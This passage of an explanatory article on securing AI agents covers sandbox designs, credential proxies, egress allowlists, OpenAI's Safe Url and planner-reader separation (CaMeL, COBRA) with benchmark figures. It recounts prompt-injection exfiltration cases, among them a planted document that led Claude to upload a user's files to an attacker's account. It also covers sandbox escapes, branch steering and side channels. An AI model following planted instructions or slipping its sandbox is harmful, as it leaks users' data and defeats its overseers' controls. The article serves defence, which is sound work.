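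The survey also suggests why some people don't use a sandbox. Of 33 current or former sandbox users, eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked setting up their tools again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Among those who did not use a sandbox, 60% had never considered it. A builder who wants people to keep a sandbox switched on has to work on these inconveniences as well as the isolation.

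### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of three products, according to where the agent works and who is watching it.

The claude.ai chat service runs generated code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. Anthropic's main concern was to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from each other, as cloud companies have long had to do. The user faces little risk because the code can't reach their computer, but the agent can't use local files or keep a workspace between sessions.

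Claude Code needs a developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine. At first it could read files freely but asked before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reasoned that developers could judge such requests. Within weeks, developers were approving so many that they paid less attention. According to Anthropic's records, users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands in the sandbox can read files and write within the workspace, but by default they can't use the network. The agent no longer had to ask about most of these commands, so permission prompts fell by 84%.

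That sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in file tools, connected tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) work directly on the host. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so an injected instruction or a careless approval could let a command run unprotected. For unattended work, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program.

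Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic did not expect them to judge shell commands, so it put the work in a virtual machine with its own kernel. The virtual machine can access only Claude's settings folder and the folder the user selects, which the user can make read-only or open to changes but not deletions. This protects the rest of the disk without relying on the user to approve commands.

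In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to grant it an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model to the host, so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault, but kept running code inside the virtual machine. It also moved locally installed tool servers to the host, partly because some of them need to communicate with other programs on the computer. Anthropic considers the added security risk of moving the loop minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code. That seems right for generated code, but a tool server on the host is outside the boundary, and its safety depends on an administrator's decision to allow it.

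The virtual machine also makes it harder for a company's security team to monitor the agent. Companies commonly install endpoint detection software, which checks a computer's files and processes for signs of an attack. To software running on the host, Cowork's virtual machine appears as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company may have to choose between stronger isolation and an agent its security team can watch, or else put monitoring inside the virtual machine from the start.

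Anthropic concludes from the three products that isolation should be stronger where users are less able to judge what the agent is doing, and that builders should prefer established sandboxes to ones they write themselves. In its experience, gVisor and the virtual machine software held up, and the flaws were in the parts Anthropic had written around them.

The hypothetical triage agent is closer to claude.ai than to Claude Code because nobody watches each command and it needs no developer's personal files. Its owner could give each issue a fresh virtual machine on a server, with a copy of one repository, and have the agent return its proposed changes as text. Deleting the machine afterwards also matters. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* warns that a sandbox shared by several users over time can carry harmful material from one session to the next, and NVIDIA adds that old sandboxes accumulate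 secrets and private code. Kubernetes can keep a pool of machines ready so that a fresh one is available quickly.

### Files that run later, outside the boundary

Even a sandbox that fully confines code while it runs can fail to protect the host, because the code may leave files behind. A coding agent usually works in a folder that the developer also uses. If the agent changes a build script there and the developer later runs it, the script runs outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions.

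Some files run automatically. Git can run scripts called hooks whenever someone commits a change, and command-line shells run a start-up file each time a developer opens a terminal. An agent's own settings can also contain commands, and NVIDIA notes that these often run outside the sandbox because many products sandbox only the shell tool.

Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran each piece of generated code in a separate Docker container. Liu and colleagues couldn't build a working attack on that design, but they report that other researchers had already found that generated code could escape by overwriting the file that configured the container (CVE-2023-37273).

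NVIDIA counts limits on writing among its mandatory controls, alongside limits on network access. Its rules divide files into three groups:

- Within the workspace, the agent may write ordinary files without asking.
- Outside the workspace, the operating system should block writes. A company-wide list should protect sensitive files, such as shell start-up files, even if the user approves a change. The user may approve other writes.
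- The agent must never change files that configure an agent, wherever they are, and no approval should permit it. Only the user may edit them, by hand.

NVIDIA also says that software should not save an approval for reuse. If a user allowed one sensible change to a configuration file, the saved approval would let an attacker's change through later.

The ban on writing to configuration files conflicts with how several products work. NVIDIA's ban covers the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session, but *Harness Engineering* finds that OpenHands tells its model to save useful facts in such a file, and that Gemini CLI's model edits one directly. An owner who enforced the ban would lose this convenient form of memory. Gemini CLI has a compromise for the reusable skills it extracts from past sessions. It puts the proposed changes in an inbox, and they take effect only after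 the user reviews them.

Products can enforce part of NVIDIA's rule inside a folder the agent can otherwise write to. OpenAI's Codex keeps Git's data and Codex's own settings read-only. Anthropic's program for sandboxing whole processes blocks writes to Git hooks, shell start-up files and some agent settings at the top of a project. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it builds its list of blocked files once at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic therefore tells users that after an unattended run they should review what the agent could write to. It also warns that other settings files may need blocking, because a sandboxed session could add commands to them that run unsandboxed at the next launch.

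Wang and Zheng's Sandlock takes a more general approach. It can keep all file changes in a separate layer, so the host's files stay unchanged while the code runs and reads back its own edits as usual. When the run ends, the user can inspect the changes and then apply or discard them.

### Reviewing code before it gains more rights

Generated code usually gains permissions when people accept it. Code that ran harmlessly in an empty virtual machine may have access to publishing tokens once it enters a build pipeline, and to customer data once a team deploys it. NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxes leaves it to the user to handle inaccurate or manipulated output, so a team needs to review code before accepting it, even if its sandbox never fails.

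The reviewer should compare the changes with the last trusted version in a clean copy of the project, because opening the agent's own folder in an editor or another agent could run code, as the flaws in Claude Code's project settings showed. The reviewer should first check the files that decide what runs: build scripts, pipeline definitions, hooks, agent settings and the list of packages to install. Automatic tests of the new code should run without the pipeline's secrets until the review is finished.

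The agent should have no way to skip this review step. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives a Kubernetes example in which the system refuses an agent's request to delete a running service and directs it to open a pull request instead, so that a person can see the proposed change before it happens. In the case Microsoft reported, the hidden code that an agent added to a documentation page had to pass the same kind of review before it could reach visitors.

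A reviewer can miss problems for the same reasons a filter can, especially in a long change at the end of the day. The environment where the code runs therefore needs a boundary too. A generated program that only has to produce a weekly report should be able to read only the data it needs and write only to the report.

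## Keeping credentials and outgoing traffic under control

A sandbox protects what is outside it, but code running inside can still use anything in it, including passwords. The most dependable way to protect a credential is therefore to keep it out of the sandbox. As Anthropic puts it, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal.

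Anthropic's hosted agent service at first broke this rule. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Claude's generated code ran in the same container as the service's credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work. Anthropic responded by moving the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. It had considered narrowing what the tokens allowed, but that would have meant assuming what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and such assumptions go out of date as models improve.

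Telling a model to keep a secret does not reliably protect it. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports experiments in which agents had a secret in their context and read text that an attacker controlled. Direct requests for the secret failed. Text that presented the disclosure as part of the task succeeded 31.9% of the time when the agent had a confidentiality rule and 38.1% when it had none, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT disclosed nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model used directly through the API leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials. ChatGPT may have had extra protection, but the researchers could not inspect the product to check.

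### How a proxy adds the real credential

An agent still has to use services that require a login. A proxy is a program that forwards network requests, and if it runs outside the sandbox, it can add the credential on the way. Claude Code on the web, which runs each coding session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, uses such a proxy for Git, the program that developers use to track changes and exchange them with GitHub. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the original design, which InfoQ (2025) also reported that November:

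1. Git in the virtual machine holds a substitute credential made for the proxy. The user's GitHub token stays on Anthropic's servers.
2. Claude runs an ordinary Git command, such as a push, which uploads changes. Git sends the request to the proxy with the substitute credential.
3. The proxy checks the credential and what the request would do.
4. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

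Code that takes over the virtual machine can copy the substitute, but GitHub would not accept it.

The check in the third step has changed since the launch. At first the proxy allowed pushes only to the branch configured for the session (a branch is a separate line of work within a repository). Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, from July 2026, still describes a limit to the session's working branch. By November, Anthropic had stopped limiting which branches a push could update, although the proxy still refused to delete branches or upload tags. Anthropic now tells owners to set that limit with GitHub's branch protection rules. GitHub is arguably a better place for the rule, since it then applies however a push arrives. But a team that has read only the launch announcement could be relying on a control that no longer exists.

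The proxy also refuses API requests for any repository not attached to the session. For services other than GitHub, a user can now store a key together with the hosts that should receive it. A proxy adds the key to requests to those hosts after they leave the virtual machine, so the key never appears in the machine's files or environment variables. Docker and E2B, which rent out sandboxes, offer the same arrangement.

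Most programs encrypt their traffic all the way to the service, so a proxy in between cannot read a request or add a credential to it. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely gives two solutions. The builder can write a custom tool that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox when the agent calls it. Alternatively, the proxy can decrypt each request, add the credential and encrypt it again, which requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. Custom tools take work for each service, but the builder can limit them to the operations the agent needs. The decrypting proxy works with any web service and can log requests or restrict them to certain addresses.

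Users can easily undo this protection by accident. If a user of Claude Code on the web sets their own GitHub token as an environment variable, the token goes into the virtual machine unchanged, and any command Claude runs can read it. Keys kept outside the sandbox but on the same computer can also be exposed if code escapes the sandbox. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, describes a since-fixed flaw that exposed such keys.

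### Limiting what a hidden credential can do

An agent that cannot read its token can still be a confused deputy, because the proxy attaches the token to any request that passes its checks, including one prompted by untrusted text.

An agent that is allowed to comment on pull requests may also be able to deploy infrastructure. Claude Code can watch a pull request and reply to reviewers under the user's GitHub account, and some projects have automation that responds to comments, for instance by starting a deployment. Anthropic warns that Claude's replies could trigger this automation, and suggests turning off the Claude Code feature for repositories where a comment can start a privileged operation.

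The owner can limit how long a credential lasts. A token that expires after an hour is nearly useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. A short lifetime protects much less against an attacker who steers the agent, because the agent needs only seconds to push a harmful change and will get a fresh token for its next task. It also helps if the owner can revoke the agent's token without affecting the user's own login. Claude Cowork allows this by giving each session's virtual machine its own token with reduced rights.

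Limiting what the token covers gives more protection against steering by planted text. If the token works for only one repository, a steered agent cannot use it to change another. Read-only access rules out changes, and Anthropic observes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that writes to a live system. But a read-only copy of a project may contain forgotten passwords, and read-only access to a customer database is enough for an attacker to steal the data if the agent can also send it out.

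Anthropic objected to relying on narrow tokens alone, not to using them. Keeping a token outside the sandbox helps prevent leaks, and narrowing its permissions limits the damage if it is misused. The two precautions are easy to combine because the proxy that holds the token can also request a narrow one.

### Whose rights the agent should use

Companies often give an agent a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. The account needs enough access to serve everyone who uses the agent. Suppose a company's assistant can read every department's files, and an intern asks it to summarise salaries. The file system returns the salary files because the assistant's account is allowed to read them. The intern has used access that the company never gave them, even though nobody injected a prompt.

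If the assistant acted with the intern's own rights, the file system would refuse. But this arrangement is dangerous when an administrator is the one asking, since planted text can then use everything the administrator can reach. A safer rule gives the agent only the rights that both the user has and the task needs:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = R_{\text{user}} \cap R_{\text{task}}$$

An administrator who asks for a spelling correction in one repository would lend the agent write access to that repository and nothing else. The same request from an intern would fail if the intern did not have write access. Someone has to define which permissions each kind of task needs, which is easy for a fixed job such as issue triage and hard for a general assistant.

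Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and expects a blend of the two. Current products mix the two approaches. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, Claude works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation. In Claude Code on the web, a stored key applies to every session in its environment, no matter who starts the session, so a key in a shared environment works much like a service account.

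### Closing the network by default

Egress control restricts which outgoing network requests a program may make. The safe default is to deny all requests except those to the few destinations the work requires. A list of forbidden destinations is much weaker, because an attacker can register a new domain at any time.

A builder can enforce the rule by removing the sandbox's network connection and leaving a single channel to a proxy outside. A program that tries to bypass the proxy then can't reach the network. Merely configuring programs to use the proxy is weaker because some ignore the setting and connect directly. Claude Code's local sandbox removes the connection and routes traffic through a proxy, which checks each requested domain against an allowlist and by default prompts the user about new ones.

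A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access, because code can get around either limit without the other. If code can read a private key and contact any server, it can send the key away without changing any files. If the network is closed but the code can write anywhere, it can plant a command in a file that runs later outside the sandbox, where the network is open. The first risk is especially relevant to Claude Code because, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can by default read almost the entire computer, although they can write only in the project folder. A developer's blog, Arrange Act Assert, mentions a newer setting that hides named credential files and variables from those commands, but users have to configure it.

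Claude Code's local proxy checks the host name that a program supplies against an allowlist but does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that code may be able to disguise its real destination. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can detect this.

Some traffic may bypass the allowlist. In Claude Code on the web, requests to GitHub, to connected tools and to most hosts that have a stored key take separate paths, so adding a key for a service also opens a route to it. Even with network access switched off, Claude Code can contact Anthropic's own service, which Anthropic says may let data out. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools bypass its egress controls entirely. The security company Pluto Security reports that the controls in Managed Agents held up under testing, but that access was unrestricted by default. Even with a careful allowlist,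 an owner still has to find out which of the agent's tools it covers.

### The approved domain that led to an attacker's account

The attack on Claude Cowork mentioned earlier got past an allowlist that worked as designed, and it had a precursor in Anthropic's chat service. In 2025 Anthropic allowed the code that Claude runs there to make network requests, by default only to a short list of domains meant for installing packages. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the list also included Anthropic's own API. Customers can upload files through that API, and the files go to whichever account's key is sent with the request.

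*Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a test in which a malicious document led Claude to save part of the user's chat history to a file and upload it to a different account. Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned the model's safety. On October 30 it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and blamed the closure on a mistake in its process. Rehberger had suggested fixing the flaw by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

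Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 with the same gap. Two days later the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, then gave it a document found online that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asked for an analysis of the files, Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to that account, and Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The estimate contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

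The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route, although it resisted injections better. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

Cowork needs Anthropic's domain to work, so the domain had to stay on the list. The fix follows the same principle as Rehberger's suggestion. A new proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token, and it blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something themselves. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Code that took full control of the machine might be able to interfere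 with the proxy there.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, though it had previously thought of its own as a set of places Claude could safely contact. Allowing a domain allows everything that anyone can do there, so the allowlist's owner needs to know what an outsider with an account on the service could receive through it. An attacker can steal data much more easily through a site that accepts uploads than through one that only serves documentation, even if a reputable company runs the site.

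By that standard, many ordinary allowlists are permissive. The default list for Claude Code on the web has more than 100 entries, chosen so that common development tools work. It includes large cloud storage and code-hosting services where anyone can open an account. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can let data leave. The owner can turn off the default list and name only the hosts a project uses, or put a broad service behind a proxy that accepts only the owner's account. The Git proxy similarly refuses requests for repositories not attached to the session.

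### Checking links with Safe Url

An agent that browses the web cannot work from a short list of domains, and just opening a page can leak data. In a harmless example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a user asks where to find cars nearby, and ChatGPT gives a link to a car search page whose address ends in "London". Opening the link reveals to the site where the user lives. Planted instructions can make an agent put more private data in the address, as the ShadowLeak attack did.

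OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites would not solve the problem of agents leaking data through links. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI's defence, Safe Url, checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to anyone's conversations. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, Safe Url looks for it in that record. If the address is there, the agent opens it, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If not, the agent tries another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI applies the check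 to pages its Atlas browser opens and to its Deep Research agent's searches and page visits.

OpenAI says Safe Url is meant to detect when information learned in a conversation would go to a third party. It tests for this indirectly, without having to recognise private information in an address. Disguising the data therefore doesn't help an attacker whose address is new, but some warnings will be false. The London link would trigger one if the crawler had never recorded it, even though the user might be happy to share the city.

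The check can also miss a leak. If an attacker can influence which of $N$ already public addresses the agent opens, that choice can convey up to $\log_2 N$ bits, even though each address is harmless by itself. Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness. He suggests blocking repeated requests for the same address within a session, which would make the channel harder to use but would not close it.

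Rehberger first reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added an initial check that December, but he later found ways around it and found Mac and iPhone apps that lacked it. He considers the current version a significant improvement and thinks the main practical risk is that OpenAI's own developers forget to use it in some product.

Safe Url also covers only data in the addresses that the agent fetches. OpenAI does not present it as a guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. PromptArmor points out that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch links themselves to display previews, so an agent that posts a link in a chat can cause a request that bypasses the agent's network rules.

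### The triage agent with fewer rights

The hypothetical triage agent held a token for 40 repositories and could read a cloud key. Sorting bug reports does not require the cloud key, so the agent's owner can move it out of the execution environment. For each new issue, a service outside the sandbox obtains a one-hour token that covers only that issue's repository. A proxy holds the token and attaches it to requests. The service must take the repository's name from GitHub's notification of the new issue. If it accepted a name from the agent, planted text could make the agent request a token for a different repository.

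The earlier table listed one harm for each combination of four sources and four actions. The next table covers those 16 harms again, assuming the repository is public and the machine holds no other code or secrets.

| Source | Shell | Repository writes | Public comments | Web requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue text** | Gone: no cloud key beside the commands | Remains, in one repository | Gone: no private code to reveal | Gone: no cloud key to send |
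| **Web pages** | Remains: a harmful program can run | Remains, in one repository | Remains: a dangerous link | Gone: no private code to leak |
| **Dependency documentation** | Remains: a hostile package can install | Remains, in one repository | Remains: a harmful recommendation | Gone: the project's data is already public |
| **Test output** | Remains: the agent can delete files | Remains, in one repository | Gone: no secret in the log | Gone: no secret in the log |

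Seven of the 16 harms disappear, and all seven depended on access to something private. The count covers only the listed examples, and a dangerous link in a comment could come from an issue as easily as from a web page.

Limiting the network to approved hosts and using a fresh virtual machine for each issue would largely contain the three remaining shell harms. Any deleted files would be lost only from a disposable copy. A hostile package could still run, but there would be nothing for it to steal, and it could contact only the approved hosts. Because the agent needs to look up web pages, the owner could give it a separate tool that fetches only addresses already in a public search index. This tool would permit small leaks, but they would hardly matter with so little private data in the machine.

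That leaves six harms: four writes to the repository and two public comments. The one-hour limit doesn't prevent any of these, because a stranger can file another issue and the agent will receive another token. A stranger could also file one in each of the project's public repositories, although the private ones are now out of reach. If the agent only needs to label and answer issues, the owner can remove its right to change code, which eliminates the four writes. If it also has to propose fixes, branch protection on GitHub can keep its changes out of the main branch until somebody merges them. Restricting the token can't block sabotaged fixes while allowing good ones, because both are permitted writes to the right repository.

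## Separating the part that plans from the part that reads

Narrowing the triage agent's token could not keep out sabotaged fixes, so its owner has to look at the earlier step where a stranger's text influences what the agent does. If the model that chooses actions never reads that text, it cannot follow instructions contained in it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues build on the rule mentioned earlier, that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, the agent must then have no tool that could corrupt or leak data. The rule also covers the agent's answers, which can leak data or mislead a later session. An agent that follows this rule cannot do every kind of task, so the researchers describe six designs for narrower jobs.

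### Six designs and what each gives up

The strictest design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions, and ordinary software carries it out without showing the model the result. This suits a shop's customer service bot that can look up a link to someone's last order or direct them to the password settings. Hostile text in an order record can't affect the model because the model never reads the record. But the bot can do only what its developers foresaw, and it can't discuss the results with the customer.

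With plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any of their results. To send today's schedule to the user's boss, an assistant would commit to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add an email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. The assistant can't revise its plan if the results show that the plan was wrong. The plan also has to be narrow. If it lets the assistant search for files and move them, planted text may still cause the assistant to copy confidential files to a public drive.

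Suppose an assistant using the map-reduce pattern has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model call examines each file and may answer only yes or no, and a later step collects the files marked yes and sends them. Malicious instructions in a file can get that file sent, which their author could also achieve with a fake invoice, but they can't affect how the assistant handles any other file. The pattern fails when a task requires reading several documents together, or when the answer doesn't fit the permitted values.

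The dual-model design allows richer answers. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If a recruiter is comparing job applicants, the privileged model can write a summary with blanks for each person's years of experience, and the quarantined model fills them in from the résumés. Because the privileged model never sees the résumés, it cannot respond to anything surprising in them. Applicants can also still lie about their experience.

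Code-then-execute extends this design. The privileged model writes a complete program, with loops and conditions, before any model reads untrusted text. A travel assistant could write a program that searches for hotels in a city, has a quarantined model rate each description against the user's wishes, and books the hotel with the highest rating. The program has to handle whatever the search might return, and a dishonest description can still get a high rating.

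Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the request itself. When a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote, the model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the request from the context before the model writes its reply. This removes any wording meant to extract a large discount, along with any legitimate detail that the query left out.

### How two models can share a task

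*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the dual-model design. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between the privileged model (the planner) and the quarantined model (the reader). If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner outputs an instruction to fetch the email and store it as `VAR1`, then another to summarize `VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the reader and stores the summary as `VAR2`. The planner then outputs an instruction to show `VAR2` to the user, without ever having received the email's text.

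Willison allowed the planner to see the reader's answer only if software can verify that it belongs to a fixed list, such as categories of email. He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection.

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner never reads the notes, but the reader takes the address from them. Someone who can edit the notes can therefore insert their own address and receive the document, without changing which actions the assistant performs.

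An agent's control flow is the choice and order of its actions, and its data flow is the movement of values between them. The dual-model design protects the control flow but leaves the data flow open to tampering.

### CaMeL, step by step

The researchers' paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), introduces CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which adds a check on the data. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the planner receives only the user's request and converts it into a program in a restricted version of Python. For the request about Bob, a simplified program might be:

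```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and a value derived from another inherits that record. CaMeL's designers call these records capabilities, a looser use of the word than Hardy's. By the last line, the interpreter has recorded that `address` came from the notes, which other people can edit. Before it sends the email, it checks a policy, which might allow messages only to addresses the user has already approved and require confirmation for any other.

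The table shows what someone who can edit the notes would achieve.

| Change to the notes | Dual-model design | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An added instruction to forward the user's mail | Nothing, because the planner never reads it and the reader has no tools | Nothing, for the same reason |
| A false address for Bob | The document goes to the attacker | The interpreter refuses or asks the user |
| The name of a different document | Bob receives the wrong document | Bob receives the wrong document, unless the policy bars him from reading it |

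CaMeL's protection against the false address still depends partly on the user. Bob's true address also comes from the notes, so the interpreter asks about it too, unless the user has already approved it. The user sees the same kind of question whether or not anyone has tampered with the notes, and has to recognise the wrong address. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden, along with the work of writing and maintaining the policies. Users also become less attentive when questions are frequent, as they did with Claude Code's permission prompts.

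The separation also helps protect privacy. The company that runs the planner never receives the user's documents, and a smaller model on the user's own computer could read them.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of a kind that CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67%, apparently from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper. They also point out that the extra model calls take time, and that the user may wait more than ten seconds if the reader has to process ten emails one after another.

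The loss is much greater with a weaker model. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL's published code with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without attacks, CaMeL solved 30.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 63.5% for the unprotected model, and used more than seven times as many tokens. In the tests with attacks, none succeeded. An ordinary agent can see the result of a poor first choice and try something else, but CaMeL's planner has to write a working program before it sees any results. The separation therefore probably hurts a weak planner more than a strong one.

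### What planted text can still change

If a user asks only for a summary of the meeting notes, no line of the program does anything dangerous. The model that reads the notes can still write a false summary, because the interpreter checks where text came from, not whether it is true. Tallam and Miller add that a summary may pass a planted instruction on to the person who reads it, who may then carry it out.

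Actions can go wrong in the same way. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, examine CaMeL's policy for sending money in AgentDojo. Roughly, it requires that the recipient's details come from the user and that the recipient be allowed to see the payment details. This fixed policy is too lax for some tasks and too strict for others. If a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up their price on the web, a false price can inflate the payment without breaking the policy. If the user instead asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks a legitimate payment because the recipient's details are in the email.

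An attacker may also learn something private without receiving any private value. Suppose a program fetches a web page once for each item in a confidential list. The requests contain nothing from the list, but whoever runs the page can count the requests and learn how long the list is. Security engineers call this a side channel. Tallam and Miller describe two others, in which a program stops with an error only when a private condition holds, or takes longer to run for some private values than for others.

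CaMeL's designers demonstrated side-channel attacks on their own system. A builder can limit how much these channels leak by capping the number of repetitions, combining many requests into one, or blocking actions inside a loop that depends on private data. Some channels are already slow. Whether an error occurs reveals one bit per run, so finding a secret number between 1 and 10,000 could take 14 runs, because 13 bits can distinguish only 8,192 possibilities.

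### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

A program written in advance can include branches for different situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with agents that operate a computer by viewing screenshots and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so its program repeatedly has a reader check a condition, such as whether a cookie notice covers the page, and then takes the matching branch. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that did not run.

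The planner needed a lot of guidance to write such programs. With a general prompt, the system solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. It solved 35 when the planner had instructions to observe, verify and only then act, along with a tool for verifying.

Foerster and colleagues report that the separated design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running as an ordinary agent, solved 109 of the automatically scored tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. The separated version solved 62 of those 109 when given five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt.

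UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 24.4% of tasks without separation. With separation, it solved about 22% on the first attempt and 29.0% when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked. The apparent improvement therefore also depends on repeated attempts.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of reader. Three readers scored within 3.3 percentage points of each other on the same 60 tasks. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best with 12 and Grok-4 came second with 10. The losses may therefore shrink as planners improve. The design needed 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Fides, a related system that calls the planner again after every step but hides the tool results from it, needed 29.6 times as many.

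Branches give an attacker a new opportunity, because the program chooses between them based on what the reader reports, and the reader reads content that strangers control. In one test, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice led the agent to a site the attacker chose. Closing cookie notices was part of the approved program, so the agent never departed from its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried using a second model to check the reader's reports, and comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, but attacks got past both checks.

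In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 attack set-ups. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against one that separates planning from reading. The 87.8% figure does not apply to the full CaMeL design, because Foerster and colleagues had left out its data policies. Those policies need actions with a clear meaning, but the same click can open a preview or confirm a payment.

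Zingrillo and colleagues propose COBRA, in which the planner sets limits on each branch in advance, such as which sites and operations it may use. Proxies then check the web requests and tool calls that a click produces. COBRA stopped every attack in the researchers' own benchmark and retained 97% of normal task performance. In an outside benchmark, 14 attacks used a forbidden operation on a permitted site, and all succeeded until COBRA had an approved description of the site's operations. COBRA also relies on a model to write the limits. The researchers checked 30 cases by hand and found the limits right in 28, too strict in one and too permissive in one.

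COBRA has the same difficulty that arose with the request about Bob. In 11 tasks, it asked the user for a missing value, such as a delivery address. It completed 10 of them when a simulated user supplied the value, but stopped in all 11 when the simulated user told it to take the value from a stored record. No attack succeeded in either condition, but the user had to look up the missing value.

Even with newer models, agents complete fewer tasks when the planner can't see the untrusted input. In October 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5 as both planner and reader, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks within five attempts, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 51.0%.

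### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Some tasks do not allow even a branching plan. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to run a project's tests and fix whatever fails. Its next step depends on the error log, and each repair may produce a different error, so no planner could list the branches beforehand. Permissions are just as hard to set in advance. An agent investigating a service that crashes only in live use may discover halfway through that it needs a log nobody thought to give it permission to read.

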